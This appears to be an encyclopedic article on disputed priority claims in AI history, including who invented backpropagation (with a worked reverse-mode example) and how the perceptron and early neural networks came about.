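# Disputed and inflated firsts in the history of artificial intelligence

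## What it means to be first

A "first" in the history of science or technology is a claim that some person, group or machine did something before anyone else. The claim is only as definite as its verb, and changing the verb can change who was first. Isaac Newton was the first to devise calculus, in the mid-1660s. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who devised it independently about ten years later, was the first to publish it, in 1684.

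Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do, has many firsts of this sort. Researchers disagree about who invented the methods that train today's systems. Companies have claimed firsts for machines that read print or recognise speech, and more recently for mathematical results. Some disputes are about an earlier inventor whom later authors did not cite. Others are about a narrow result that a company advertised as a broad one, or a prize that fixed one version of events in public memory. The disputes also matter to forecasters and AI safety researchers (who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm), because both groups use this history when they argue about how progress happens.

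### Five kinds of first

Someone can be first to have an idea, to publish it, to make it work, to show others what it is good for, or to sell it. One person seldom does all five. io9's *Stigler's Law*, an article on misnamed discoveries, gives the example of the Kuiper belt, the ring of small bodies beyond Neptune to which Pluto belongs. Frederick Leonard theorised that there was such a belt soon after Pluto was discovered in 1930. Gerard Kuiper, after whom it is named, wrote in 1951 that one could have existed when the solar system was young, but he was fairly sure that it had since gone. David Jewitt and Jane Luu announced the first definitive evidence of the belt in 1992.

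Showing others how an idea is useful can take longer than coming up with it. Abraham de Moivre introduced the bell-shaped curve of statistics 61 years before Carl Friedrich Gauss popularised it, and according to io9, other mathematicians took notice only after Gauss had used it. Selling an invention is also different from demonstrating it. Joseph Swan demonstrated a carbon-filament lamp in Newcastle early in 1879, some months before Thomas Edison's successful test that October, but Edison's company sold lamps along with the generators and wiring they needed, and Edison is now better known.

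These kinds of first also leave different evidence. A publication has a date, which is one reason historians rely on publications so heavily. Evidence for who first had an idea is usually a notebook, a letter or somebody's memory, often decades old by the time anyone asks. Who first made something work is the hardest to establish, because people have to agree on how well it must work, and for whom.

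Priority means having done or published something before anyone else. Influence means having caused later workers to use an idea, whether or not one had it first. De Moivre has priority for the bell curve, and Gauss has much of the influence. Dates are enough to establish priority, but establishing influence requires a route by which the idea reached the people who used it, such as a citation, a teacher or a borrowed design. A lineage, the chain of earlier work from which a method is said to descend, is properly a claim about influence, but people often assemble one from priority alone by listing older work that looks similar, which is much weaker evidence of descent.

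A qualified first is a claim that is true only with a limiting word, such as "commercial" or "practical". Edmond Halley was the first to predict a comet's return by calculation, but astronomers had recorded that comet since at least 240 BC. An inflated first is a claim that is false as stated or that people hear as broader than the evidence allows. The claim about Halley is honest as it stands, but it becomes inflated when writers drop "predict" and call him the comet's discoverer. Even a true claim can be inflated, because a firm can announce the first commercial machine of some kind and leave most readers thinking that it built the first machine of that kind.

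Independent rediscovery means finding something without knowing that others have already found it. It is hard to establish because it requires proof of ignorance. Leibniz had seen some of Newton's papers in London in 1676, and Newton's supporters used this against Leibniz in the dispute over who invented calculus. In 1712 a committee of the Royal Society, the British scientific academy, found in favour of Newton, who was the Society's president and had drafted the report himself. Historians now accept that Leibniz invented calculus independently. The committee's version is a good example of an official history, the simplified account of a past dispute that a field teaches and repeats, often as the winners told it. AI has an official history about the perceptron, an early neural network.

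### Why scientists fight over priority

In his 1957 paper "Priorities in Scientific Discovery", the American sociologist Robert K. Merton traced priority disputes to the institution of science. He thought vanity was an inadequate explanation because many of the disputants were otherwise modest, and friends and bystanders with nothing to gain often joined in. Science values originality above almost everything else, and scientists who publish a finding give it away for anyone to use, keeping only the acknowledgement that they were its source. Denying them that acknowledgement therefore takes the only property they have in the work, and onlookers who share the values of science react as they would to a theft.

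Scientists are also expected to be humble, which makes it awkward for them to claim priority. Charles Darwin disliked the idea of writing for the sake of priority but admitted that he would be vexed if someone else published first. Merton returned to the subject eleven years later in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), where he described scientists as rewarded mainly in "the coin of recognition" from their peers and added that this recognition shapes both their self-image and their public image.

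In interviews with the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, Nobel laureates in the United States repeatedly observed that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and little-known scientists get too little for comparable ones. Merton, who drew largely on these interviews, called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have shall be given more. It appears mainly when a famous and an unknown scientist write a paper together, and readers remember the famous name, or when they make the same discovery separately, and the famous one ordinarily gets the main credit. One laureate described a scientist, now "a footnote", who had the idea for an experiment but could not interest anyone in it. Three others eventually did the experiment and won the Nobel Prize.

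The laureates' evidence is only testimony, though they are more believable than the losers would be because they were describing a bias in their own favour. Merton also reported a survey of how well American physicists knew one another's work. Nobel laureates had a visibility score of 85, members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, winners of lesser awards 38 and physicists with no awards 17. These figures fit the hypothesis, but prizewinners might also have scored higher because they had done better work. Merton called the figures tangential because they concerned a person's whole output and not particular papers. As a cleaner test, he proposed taking discoveries that scientists of unequal rank had made separately and using citation indexes to see whose version others cited sooner and more widely.

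Prizes distort the record even when the judges are unbiased. The French Academy has forty seats, and Descartes, Molière, Rousseau and Proust never had one. Merton borrowed the phrase "the 41st chair" for the place such people occupy. Those in the Nobel Prize's 41st chair include Dmitri Mendeleev, who drew up the periodic table, and Oswald Avery, whose experiments identified DNA as the carrier of heredity. Merton thought that the prize rarely went to inferior work but inevitably missed some great work, because the number of awards is fixed while the number of great discoveries varies, and because someone the committee passes over in life cannot win after death. The lack of a Nobel Prize is therefore very poor evidence that someone did nothing important, even though winning one is decent evidence that they did.

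Names are even worse evidence of who was first. In 1980 Stephen Stigler, a statistician at the University of Chicago, proposed what became Stigler's law: "No scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer." Stigler told io9 that the idea came from an invitation to contribute to a volume in Merton's honour. Merton had written about discoveries that several people make separately, and about eponymy, the practice of naming things after people, as one of the highest rewards in science. Stigler already knew of a number of misapplied names and saw why one should expect them. Working scientists choose the names, usually long after the discovery, when its origins are harder to trace, and they have little reason to do a historian's research. They also tend to honour a person's general importance to the field, even when the name attaches to one particular result.

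Stigler made the law an example of itself by crediting its substance to Merton. H. C. Kennedy had also proposed "Boyer's law", which makes the same claim for mathematics, in 1972. Taken literally, Stigler's law is false, since some discoveries do carry the right name, and a collection of striking examples cannot show how often discoveries are misnamed. Discoveries are not always named after the more famous person either. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is named after a sixteenth-century English merchant, although Nicolaus Copernicus had described it in 1519, the year of Gresham's birth. The name of a method is therefore a clue to who brought it to people's attention, but little evidence of who had it first.

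### Whether priority matters

A sceptic could accept everything Merton found and still conclude that only the claimants should care who was first, because independent discovery is so common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 cases of it, and Merton wrote of thousands. *Merton's sociology of science* (2009) quotes his inference that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention. If that is right, someone else would have made the discovery at about the same time anyway.

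Merton also supplied the sceptic's other premise, that science is a public activity and "only work that is effectively perceived and utilized by other scientists" advances it. This is a practical concern, because by the figures Merton cited, any one chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. On this view, even the Matthew effect is partly useful. It is unfair to the unknown scientist, but a famous name gets an idea noticed. Repeated discovery also gives an overlooked idea another chance. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, adds that Merton thought repeated discovery helps to confirm that a finding is true. Together, these points suggest that historians should study influence rather than priority.

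This is a strong argument about justice between scientists, but people also use dates and lineages as evidence about how progress happens, and errors in that evidence do damage. Suppose that someone devises a method in 1960, nobody notices, someone else devises it again in 1985, and it becomes useful in 2010, when computers are fast enough. An observer who knows only about the 1985 work may conclude that the field was waiting for a clever idea until then. One who also knows about the 1960 work sees that the gap between idea and use was 50 years instead of 25, and has reason to think that the lack of this idea was never what held the field back. The two observers will make different guesses about what would speed up the next advance.

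The sceptic's first premise also depends on the record that the sceptic dismisses. Nobody can count independent discoveries without knowing who found what, when, and whether the later finder had heard of the earlier one. Someone must also judge whether two people found the same thing, and a generous judge will find many more matches than a strict one. Discovery may well be inevitable, at least for ideas that many people are close to, but that conclusion depends on careful work on priority and so cannot be a reason for not doing that work.

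Priority matters when asking how early someone could have had an idea, but it doesn't settle every question. Influence determines what would have happened if a particular paper had never appeared, and an obscure forerunner whom no one read has no bearing on that. Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions with evidence for the other.

In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was unusually frank about how he assembled a lineage for the field. He started from recent results and worked backwards through "citations of citations", then consulted experts because many publications had not acknowledged earlier work. The survey has 888 references, but he concedes in the preface that he may have missed important work and that familiarity with his own research group surely biased the selection. Anyone who uses this method faces the same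 limits, because it finds only the earlier work that authors chose to cite or that experts remember.

### The parts of a neural network

Many of the disputed firsts in AI concern neural networks, which consist of many simple processors, or units, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A typical unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed function and sends the answer on. Units usually come in layers. The input layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, and the output layer gives the result, such as which letter the picture shows. A hidden layer is any layer between the two.

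Training means adjusting the weights until the network does what its builders want. Most commonly, they have a set of examples with the right answers attached. For each example, they compute the error between the network's output and the right answer, often as half the square of the difference. They look for weights that make the total error small, hoping that the network will then also do well on examples it was not trained on.

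A network with a single weight, which multiplies its input by that weight, shows how the adjustment works. Suppose the input is 2, the weight is 0.5 and the right answer is 3. The output is 1, and the error, defined as half the square of the difference between output and answer, is 2. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes as the weight rises, which is the output minus the answer (−2) times the input (2), or −4. The rate is negative, so raising the weight slightly lowers the error. Training moves the weight a small step in that direction, here by a tenth of 4, to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the error falls to 0.72. Repeating the step brings the output closer to 3.

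A real network has many weights, and each has its own rate of this kind. The list of these rates is the gradient. It gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so training changes the weights in the opposite direction, a procedure called gradient descent.

For a weight that feeds an output unit, the calculation is nearly as easy as in the example, because the right answer for that unit is known. The calculation is harder for a weight that feeds a hidden unit, because no one supplies a right answer for that unit and the weight affects the error only through everything that comes after it. Schmidhuber describes this as a problem of assigning credit, which means working out which of the adjustable parts are responsible for a good or bad result. Backpropagation solves it with one backward pass through the network, from the output to the input, that computes how every weight affects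 the error.

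## Who invented backpropagation

Backpropagation is a special case of reverse mode, a general method for computing derivatives from the output of a calculation back to its inputs. Between about 1960 and 1986, aircraft engineers, a student of rounding errors, modellers of chemical plants and several neural network researchers each arrived at some version of it, mostly without knowing about the others. The popular account credits the most recent of them. The consultancy McKinsey, for example, writes in a short history of AI that Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams solved the training problem in 1986. It adds that some practitioners credit the invention to a Finn, Seppo Linnainmaa, whose work it wrongly dates to the 1960s. Several early texts contain only part of the method, so the claims are hard to judge without knowing what the full method includes.

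### The backward pass, step by step

Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains reverse mode with a tiny calculation taken from one of Linnainmaa's papers. It has two inputs, u₀ and u₁, and three steps, each of which combines two earlier numbers. Griewank leaves the operations open. Suppose they are:

- u₂ = u₀ × u₁
- u₃ = u₁ + u₂
- u₄ = u₂ × u₃

With u₀ = 2 and u₁ = 3, the forward pass gives u₂ = 6, u₃ = 9 and u₄ = 54. The task is to find how fast the final result, u₄, changes as each input changes. To do this, the backward pass starts from the end and calculates a sensitivity sᵢ for every number uᵢ. The sensitivity sᵢ is the rate at which u₄ changes as uᵢ changes.

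- s₄ = 1, because the result changes one for one with itself.
- s₃ = 6, because u₃ affects the result only through the last step, which multiplies it by u₂ = 6.
- s₂ = 9 + 6 × 1 = 15. The last step multiplies u₂ by u₃ = 9, and u₂ also raises u₃ one for one, which has a sensitivity of 6.
- s₁ = 15 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 36, because u₁ feeds both u₂ (at a rate of u₀ = 2) and u₃ (at a rate of 1).
- s₀ = 15 × 3 = 45, because u₀ feeds only u₂, at a rate of u₁ = 3.

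The two derivatives are therefore 45 and 36. As a check, raising u₀ from 2 to 2.01 raises the result from 54 to about 54.45. The same rule works for any calculation of this kind. The sensitivity of uᵢ is the sum, over all later numbers that uᵢ feeds directly, of each number's sensitivity times the local rate. In a neural network, the weights are among the inputs and the final result is the error, so the sensitivities of the weights are the gradient.

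Another way to get the answer is to follow every path from an input to the output, multiply the rates along each path and add the products. There are two paths from u₀ and three from u₁. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the depth of the calculation, and many of them share stretches. The backward pass computes the value for each shared stretch once (such as the 15 above) and reuses it.

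This is why computing a full gradient takes so little work. The alternative is to nudge one input at a time and rerun the calculation, so a network with a million weights would need a million and one runs for a single training step. The backward pass adds a fixed amount of work for each forward step, however many inputs there are. Each forward multiplication leads to two backward ones, one for each number multiplied, so the two passes together use three times as many multiplications as the calculation alone. When other operations are counted too, the total is always less than six times the work of the original calculation, and typically two or three times, according to *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015). Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Philip Wolfe complaining in 1982 that people still commonly believed the work grew with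 the number of inputs.

The method has two limitations. The computer has to store the intermediate results because the backward pass uses them in reverse order, so the memory needed grows with the length of the calculation. The saving also depends on having few outputs, since each one needs its own set of sensitivities. Training a network is the ideal case because the error is a single number.

The method also requires every forward step to have a useful local rate of change, because each backward step multiplies by it. This requirement prevented early neural network researchers from using the method. Units in the networks of the 1950s and 1960s gave 1 if their input exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. A small change of input doesn't change the output of such a unit, except at the threshold, where the output jumps and has no derivative. The backward pass therefore multiplies by zero, and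 every weight behind the unit seems to have no effect on the error.

In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams replaced the hard threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If a unit's output is o, the curve's slope is o(1 − o), which is largest when o is 0.5. Bernard Widrow, who built some of the early networks, later wrote with a colleague that backpropagation had never occurred to researchers in the 1960s largely because they worked almost exclusively with hard thresholds. Olazaran (1991) quotes this in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis based on interviews with many of those involved, along with a similar remark by Terrence Sejnowski, who thought the change looked very small but was "like night to day" mathematically.

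### Control theory, and where the name came from

Aircraft engineers did not have this problem, because aircraft move smoothly. Control theory is the study of how to steer a system over time, such as how to fly a plane to a given height using as little fuel as possible. The plane's state at each moment depends on its state just before and on what the pilot does. To improve a trial flight, an engineer needs to know how a small change in the controls at each moment would affect the outcome. The efficient way to find out is to calculate backwards from the end of the flight.

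Henry Kelley worked at the manufacturer Grumman and published "Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths" in 1960, according to the biographical article *Henry J. Kelley*. Arthur Bryson published a similar method in 1961, and the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues had derived backward equations of the same kind. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus gave a simpler derivation that used only the chain rule, the calculus rule for multiplying rates of change along a sequence of steps.

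*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes the correspondence between control theory and neural networks. Each layer corresponds to a moment in time and its weights to the controls, and the quantities that control theorists carry backwards are the sensitivities above. The paper says that people have known of this connection since the 1980s, about twenty years after Kelley's work.

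*Who invented backpropagation?* (Schmidhuber, 2014), a message to a machine learning mailing list, describes the control theorists' methods of the early 1960s as already efficient in the sense that they reused intermediate results. But these methods passed derivatives from each stage to the one before it using full tables of rates, and the control theorists did not explicitly address links that skip a stage or savings from missing connections. The small calculation above has a link that skips a stage, since u₁ feeds u₃ directly as well as through u₂. Schmidhuber allows that these refinements may have seemed too obvious to mention.

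This gap is fairly small. The typical network of 1986 had plain layers with no links that skipped a layer, and the control methods already covered that case. Yann LeCun, one of the people who later rediscovered backpropagation, wrote in 1988 that one could credit Pontryagin with it. Olazaran objects that resemblances in control engineering explain nothing about how the neural network method developed unless somebody drew on them. The objection is right about influence, but it doesn't affect the question of who invented the method first.

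The name comes from neural networks. In a 1962 book, Frank Rosenblatt, who devised the perceptron, described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" for training the connections into the hidden units as well as those into the output units. He recognised that this raises the problem of assigning credit. His procedure took the errors at the output and used rules of thumb to assign errors to the hidden units. He wrote that no quantitative theory of such systems was available. The procedure isn't backpropagation in the modern sense, because his units had hard thresholds and so it involved no derivatives. It did have some influence, as Rumelhart later recalled knowing about Rosenblatt's attempt to send error signals back across layers and thinking that it lacked a principled basis.

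The claim for Shun'ichi Amari, a Japanese engineer, concerns gradient descent, which he proposed in 1967 for systems with several nonlinear stages. His 1968 book, published in Japanese, included a small simulation of a multilayer network. Gradient descent is easy to confuse with backpropagation, which is a fast way to compute the gradient, but gradient descent also works with slower methods. Schmidhuber lists Amari's paper among those that discussed minimising errors by gradient descent, and credits Linnainmaa with the first explicit description of the efficient general method.

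### Linnainmaa's rounding errors

Seppo Linnainmaa joined the first computer science class at the University of Helsinki in 1967. People in Helsinki had to travel to Copenhagen for heavy computing jobs, and he told Griewank that the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park on a sunny afternoon in 1970. His master's thesis of that year, in Finnish, was about rounding error. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so each step in a long calculation introduces a small error, and he wanted to know how much each one contributes to the error in the final result.

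The backward pass is a way to answer the same question. In the example above, a rounding error of 0.01 in u₂ shifts the final result by about 0.15, because u₂ has a sensitivity of 15.

*Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error* (Linnainmaa, 1976), an English article drawn from the thesis, shows the method most clearly. While a program runs, the computer records which numbers each operation combined and the two local rates of change. A procedure Linnainmaa called Algorithm T then reads these records in reverse. It gives the final result a coefficient of 1. For each operation, it multiplies the coefficient of the operation's result by each local rate and adds the product to the coefficient of the corresponding operand. This is the same arithmetic as in the worked example, and it applies to any sequence of operations, whether or not they are arranged in layers. Linnainmaa also pointed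 out that the coefficients are partial derivatives, so he knew he was computing a gradient.

In his only timing test, on a Burroughs B6700 computer, Linnainmaa evaluated a polynomial of degree 1,000 with and without computing the coefficients. Computing them made the program take about 20 times as long. He attributed the slowdown to bookkeeping rather than arithmetic, and thought that a lower-level programming language might halve the ratio. A reader in 1976 could have worked out from the operation counts that the method should compute gradients efficiently, but the test did not demonstrate it.

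The article is about numerical analysis and does not discuss neural networks. Griewank reports that Linnainmaa did not promote the method as a way to get gradients with little computation, and that it drew little response until Griewank telephoned from the United States in the late 1980s. By then others had rediscovered it. Bernt Speelpenning arrived at it in 1980 while trying to make a computer generate derivative code automatically, and wrote the first program that did so. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague asked for an example of a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

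Linnainmaa may not have been the first to have the idea, even in this general form. According to Griewank, Gerardi Ostrowski discovered reverse mode and used it for models of chemical processes about five years earlier. Ostrowski's paper came out in 1971, after Linnainmaa's thesis, though probably few people read the thesis.

### How Werbos was turned away

Paul Werbos was the first person known to have both had the efficient general method and wanted to use it on neural networks. He was a doctoral student at Harvard around 1970, and says he got the idea from Freud, who had described emotional energy as flowing backwards from an effect to its cause, in proportion to the strength of the association between them. Werbos says he turned this into a way to calculate derivatives, which he called dynamic feedback.

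Werbos told Olazaran that his thesis committee found the work too complicated and sent him to get the backing of someone reputable. In 1970 or 1971 he went to Marvin Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had recently written *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple networks, with Seymour Papert. Werbos argued that because a neuron's activity varies continuously, one can take derivatives through it, and that this was a way round the book's conclusions. By his account, Minsky answered that every neural modeller knew neurons were 0-or-1 devices, and told him the work was not promising.

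Minsky remembered it too. When Olazaran asked him about research funding in the 1960s, Minsky brought up an unnamed person who had had the idea of backpropagation early, and agreed at once when Olazaran suggested Werbos. He still thought it was "not a good discovery". He said it typically took 100,000 repetitions, could not learn anything difficult and was "certainly trivial". The exchange is useful evidence for Werbos's claim because Minsky had no reason to support it.

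In 1972, Werbos cut the idea down to a 20-page paper on training multilayer networks. A Harvard scientist told him that it was now clear and would work, but that it was not enough for a doctorate. Werbos found a thesis topic through Karl Deutsch, a political scientist whose model of nationalism and social communication needed fitting to data. He used dynamic feedback to fit it and received his doctorate in 1974. The thesis therefore demonstrates the method on political forecasting and has only some preliminary remarks on neural networks.

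Werbos's thesis earned him a degree but did not attract readers. Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, later admitted that Werbos had lent him the thesis in 1975 and that it had soon disappeared under other papers on his desk. The title referred to prediction and analysis in the behavioural sciences, and Kanal wondered whether mentioning neural networks in it would have made any difference.

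Werbos's next chance came at a conference in 1981. The abstract of the resulting paper, Werbos (1982), *Applications of advances in nonlinear sensitivity analysis*, lists "artificial intelligence and neuron modelling" among the uses of a family of methods for computing derivatives. Schmidhuber calls this the first application of efficient backpropagation specific to neural networks. Olazaran says more cautiously that the paper makes explicit allusions to a possible application, and quotes a passage about networks of units working in parallel, which would need derivatives for all their parameters without too much computation. Olazaran's description seems more accurate if "application" means training a network and reporting the results. At the Department of Energy, Werbos applied the method to a model of the natural gas market.

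Werbos also believes the idea reached the 1986 authors from him by word of mouth. He told Olazaran that he had heard a stranger at a party near Harvard describe Werbos's method under another name. He also said he had proposed a neural network project in 1981 to Charles Smith, a mathematician at MIT, who turned him down and later helped fund the group around Rumelhart. Werbos added that he was not accusing anyone of plagiarism. Rumelhart flatly denied the connection. He said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publishing and would have been happy to cite him.

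Olazaran treats the matter as an unproved allegation, and what other evidence there is favours Rumelhart. It was David Parker, who also rediscovered backpropagation, who came across Werbos's work. Baydin and colleagues report that Rumelhart's group learned of Parker only after making their own discovery.

### The 1986 paper

Rumelhart was a psychologist in San Diego and a leader of the Parallel Distributed Processing group, which was trying to revive neural networks as models of the mind. He worked out backpropagation in 1982, starting from a rule that Widrow and Marcian Hoff had devised for networks without hidden units. The rule changes each weight in proportion to the error at the output and the signal coming in. In a 1990s interview for an oral history of the field, Rumelhart said that they pretended the units were linear, worked out the derivatives and then put the sigmoids in.

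In the published version, each unit receives an error signal δ. For an output unit with output o and right answer t,

δ = o(1 − o)(t − o).

For a hidden unit with output o,

δ = o(1 − o) × (the sum, over the units it feeds, of each unit's δ times the connecting weight).

The computer calculates every δ, working backwards from the output, before it changes any weights. It then changes each weight by a small constant times the δ of the receiving unit times the signal that came through the connection. The second formula is the recurrence from the worked example with the slope of the sigmoid as an extra factor.

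Hinton, who worked with Rumelhart, was not impressed at first. In an interview for the same oral history, he recalled telling Rumelhart why the method would not work. His first reason, taken from Rosenblatt's book, was that hidden units that start out identical receive identical corrections, so they never learn to do different things. Small random starting weights solve this. He also expected the method to get stuck in local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, even though better settings exist elsewhere. He then tried to reproduce an obscure effect with the method, failed, and lost interest.

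Hinton spent more than a year working on the Boltzmann machine, a network with random units that he and Sejnowski had devised, instead of backpropagation, but concluded that it was too slow and also got stuck. When he came back to backpropagation, his students refused to program it because they thought real-valued neurons were unrealistic, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend. He nearly gave up again when his test network, which had to pass eight patterns through three hidden units, did not form the tidy binary code he expected. He had decided that the method wasn't much good before he looked at the error and found that it was zero.

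Parker in the United States and LeCun in France described similar methods in 1985, apparently independently. Rumelhart thought that Parker had been working on the idea since about 1982 and that Parker's version was the closer of the two. According to Olazaran, they had no open priority dispute. LeCun wrote that people should not overlook the importance of the 1986 work: "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm."

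Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams mostly added evidence that backpropagation worked. They trained networks on a range of small tasks and reported that local minima, the standard objection, rarely mattered in practice. They presented this as an answer to Minsky and Papert, who had judged in *Perceptrons* that extending their analysis to multilayer networks would probably be sterile. Sejnowski found backpropagation about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine, and used it to train NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that learned to pronounce English text. By the late 1980s, researchers were using the method on a wide variety of problems.

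Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that backpropagation was "merely a particular way to compute a gradient", and that methods that improve a system by small steps perform worse on larger problems. Their description of backpropagation was correct, and the 1986 experiments were small, as they pointed out. But their prediction about larger problems was wrong, since researchers now use backpropagation to train networks with billions of weights.

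Minsky and Papert also gave Olazaran conflicting accounts of why no one had done this earlier. Papert said that anybody could have run the 1986 experiments without much funding even in the 1960s, and that it would have made no difference. Minsky said that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. If Papert is right about the computing, the long delay, which AI forecasters sometimes treat as evidence, was due more to hard thresholds and lack of interest than to hardware.

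### Three answers

The table lists the main claims. The last column covers use by neural network researchers only, because several of these methods were in regular use in other fields.

| Year | Who | What they derived | For neural networks? | Demonstrated? | Did later network researchers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus | Backward calculation of gradients, stage by stage | No | Yes, on problems of control | Werbos cited related work; little sign of other use |
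| 1962 | Rosenblatt | Rules of thumb for errors at hidden units | Yes | Partly | Rumelhart knew of it |
| 1967 | Amari | Gradient descent through several nonlinear stages | Yes | Small simulation | No known route to the 1986 paper |
| About 1965, published 1971 | Ostrowski | Reverse mode | No | Yes, on chemical process models | No known use |
| 1970, in English 1976 | Linnainmaa | Reverse mode for any sequence of operations | No | Yes, on rounding errors | No known use before the late 1980s |
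| 1974, 1982 | Werbos | Reverse mode for general nonlinear systems | Proposed | Yes, but on political and economic models | Parker found it; wider use unproved |
| 1985 | Parker; LeCun | Backpropagation or something close to it | Yes | Less widely than in 1986 | The 1986 paper soon overshadowed them |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Backpropagation for layered networks | Yes | Yes, on many small tasks | Yes, very widely |

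If inventing the method means being first to publish it in full generality, the best answer is Linnainmaa. Ostrowski may have had it sooner, but Griewank's account is weak evidence for that. If only plain layered networks matter, one could reasonably credit the earlier work of Kelley and Bryson, since their methods already did what such networks need. The choice between 1960 and 1970 therefore depends on how much generality one requires, not on any disputed fact.

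Werbos invented backpropagation if that means being the first to see that the method could train neural networks. His 1974 thesis and 1982 paper are both on record, and Minsky's recollection supports the story that Werbos had the idea before either. Amari is the main rival, with the stronger claim if the credit belongs to whoever first proposed training multilayer networks by gradient descent at all. There is little evidence that either man's work influenced the 1986 paper.

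If inventing backpropagation means being first to show other people what the method was good for, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams invented it. Rumelhart defended their claim in a similar way in his oral history interview. He counted at least three independent discoveries, and said that his group had made one of them and also "realized what we could do with them". He conceded that they might have done better scholarship and looked for precursors. His defence supports a claim to influence, and Werbos half accepted it in 1988, when he wrote that his own, more general formulation lacked the "concrete, specialized appeal" of Rumelhart's. It would not support a claim to have had the idea first, which is how readers tend to understand a popular history that says the three solved the problem in 1986. The argument returned when Hinton won the Honda Prize and later a share of a Nobel Prize.

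Even the influence of the 1986 paper is easy to overstate. Parker and LeCun had developed much the same method in 1985, so the field would probably have had backpropagation within a few years without the paper, though perhaps with less enthusiasm.

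## The perceptron and the book said to have ended neural networks

Frank Rosenblatt achieved an important first with the perceptron, but a narrower one than the popular account claims, and neural network research was already shrinking when the book said to have ended it came out in 1969. In the popular account, Rosenblatt built the first neural network, the perceptron, in 1958, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book then destroyed the field by proving that a perceptron could not compute one of the simplest functions in logic. By the time Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their work on backpropagation in 1986, many people believed that the book had ended the research. *Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron*, a blog post (Strick van Linschoten, 2021), repeats both parts of the account. It says that people usually describe Rosenblatt's machine as the first based on an artificial neuron,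 and that Minsky and Papert's critique "inadvertently triggered the first AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding.

### Neural networks before the perceptron

Histories of neural networks usually begin in 1943, when Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, published a mathematical model of the neuron. A neuron in their model fires if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches its threshold and no inhibitory input is active. Otherwise it stays silent. A neuron with two excitatory inputs therefore computes "and" if its threshold is 2, and "or" if its threshold is 1. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such neurons could express the statements of elementary logic. But the connections were fixed, so the networks could not learn, and someone had to design each one.

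Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist, suggested in 1949 that the brain learns by strengthening the connection between two neurons when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. Two years later, Minsky and Dean Edmonds, a physics student, built a machine at Harvard that worked in a similar way. It had about 300 vacuum tubes and stored what it learned in the positions of 40 control knobs, which it turned with motors and electric clutches. Minsky told Olazaran that it was a random network without layers. When it did something good, the operator rewarded it, which strengthened the connections it had just used, and punishment weakened them. Minsky said it learned some things and not others. In 1954 B. G. Farley and W. A. Clark also studied learning by simulating a randomly connected network on a digital computer.

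Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, therefore did not create the first neural network, or even the first that learned. Olazaran thinks Minsky's machine may have been the first built, and calls Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I, the first important one. This qualified claim is rather vague, since people can disagree about what counts as important.

The popular date for the machine, 1958, is also doubtful. *The New Yorker* reported that year that the first perceptron "has yet to be built" and existed only as a computer simulation. Olazaran dates the Mark I towards the end of the 1950s, and *Kernelled Connections* (2020), an essay on the perceptron's history, dates it to 1962. 1958 is a better date for Rosenblatt's first important papers and his public demonstration than for the machine.

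The Mark I filled a room. It had 400 light sensors in a square grid, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 sensors through wires that Rosenblatt's team connected more or less at random. Rosenblatt believed that the fine wiring of the brain was random, and his colleague David Block argued that if a random network could learn, a carefully designed one certainly could. The wiring between the sensors and the association units never changed, and training adjusted only the weights between the association units and the response units. These weights were resistors turned by electric motors.

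Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford University built a suitcase-sized rival to the perceptron called ADALINE, for "adaptive linear neuron". Widrow recalled that Rosenblatt published his learning rule in January or February 1960 and that theirs followed in June, and said the two groups had worked independently. He remembered taking an ADALINE to Cornell and solving a small problem in front of Rosenblatt and his students, who then had "a hell of a time" getting the perceptron to do the same. He blamed the perceptron's random wiring, which he thought broke up the structure of a picture. This is a competitor's recollection, but Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which built the third large machine of the period, also decided against random wiring.

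### What the Navy showed in July 1958

The Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt's work, presented it to the press in Washington in July 1958. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM 704. According to the *New York Times*, the computer was shown 100 squares, each placed at random on the left or right of a field, and identified the correct side 97 times. Rosenblatt said it had learned the difference after 30 or 40 squares.

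The *Times* reported that the Navy had revealed the "embryo" of a computer it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A second article credited Rosenblatt with predicting that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech from one language to another, although he called translation a difficult step. The *Times* attributed the remark about consciousness to the Navy, so it is poor evidence of what Rosenblatt believed.

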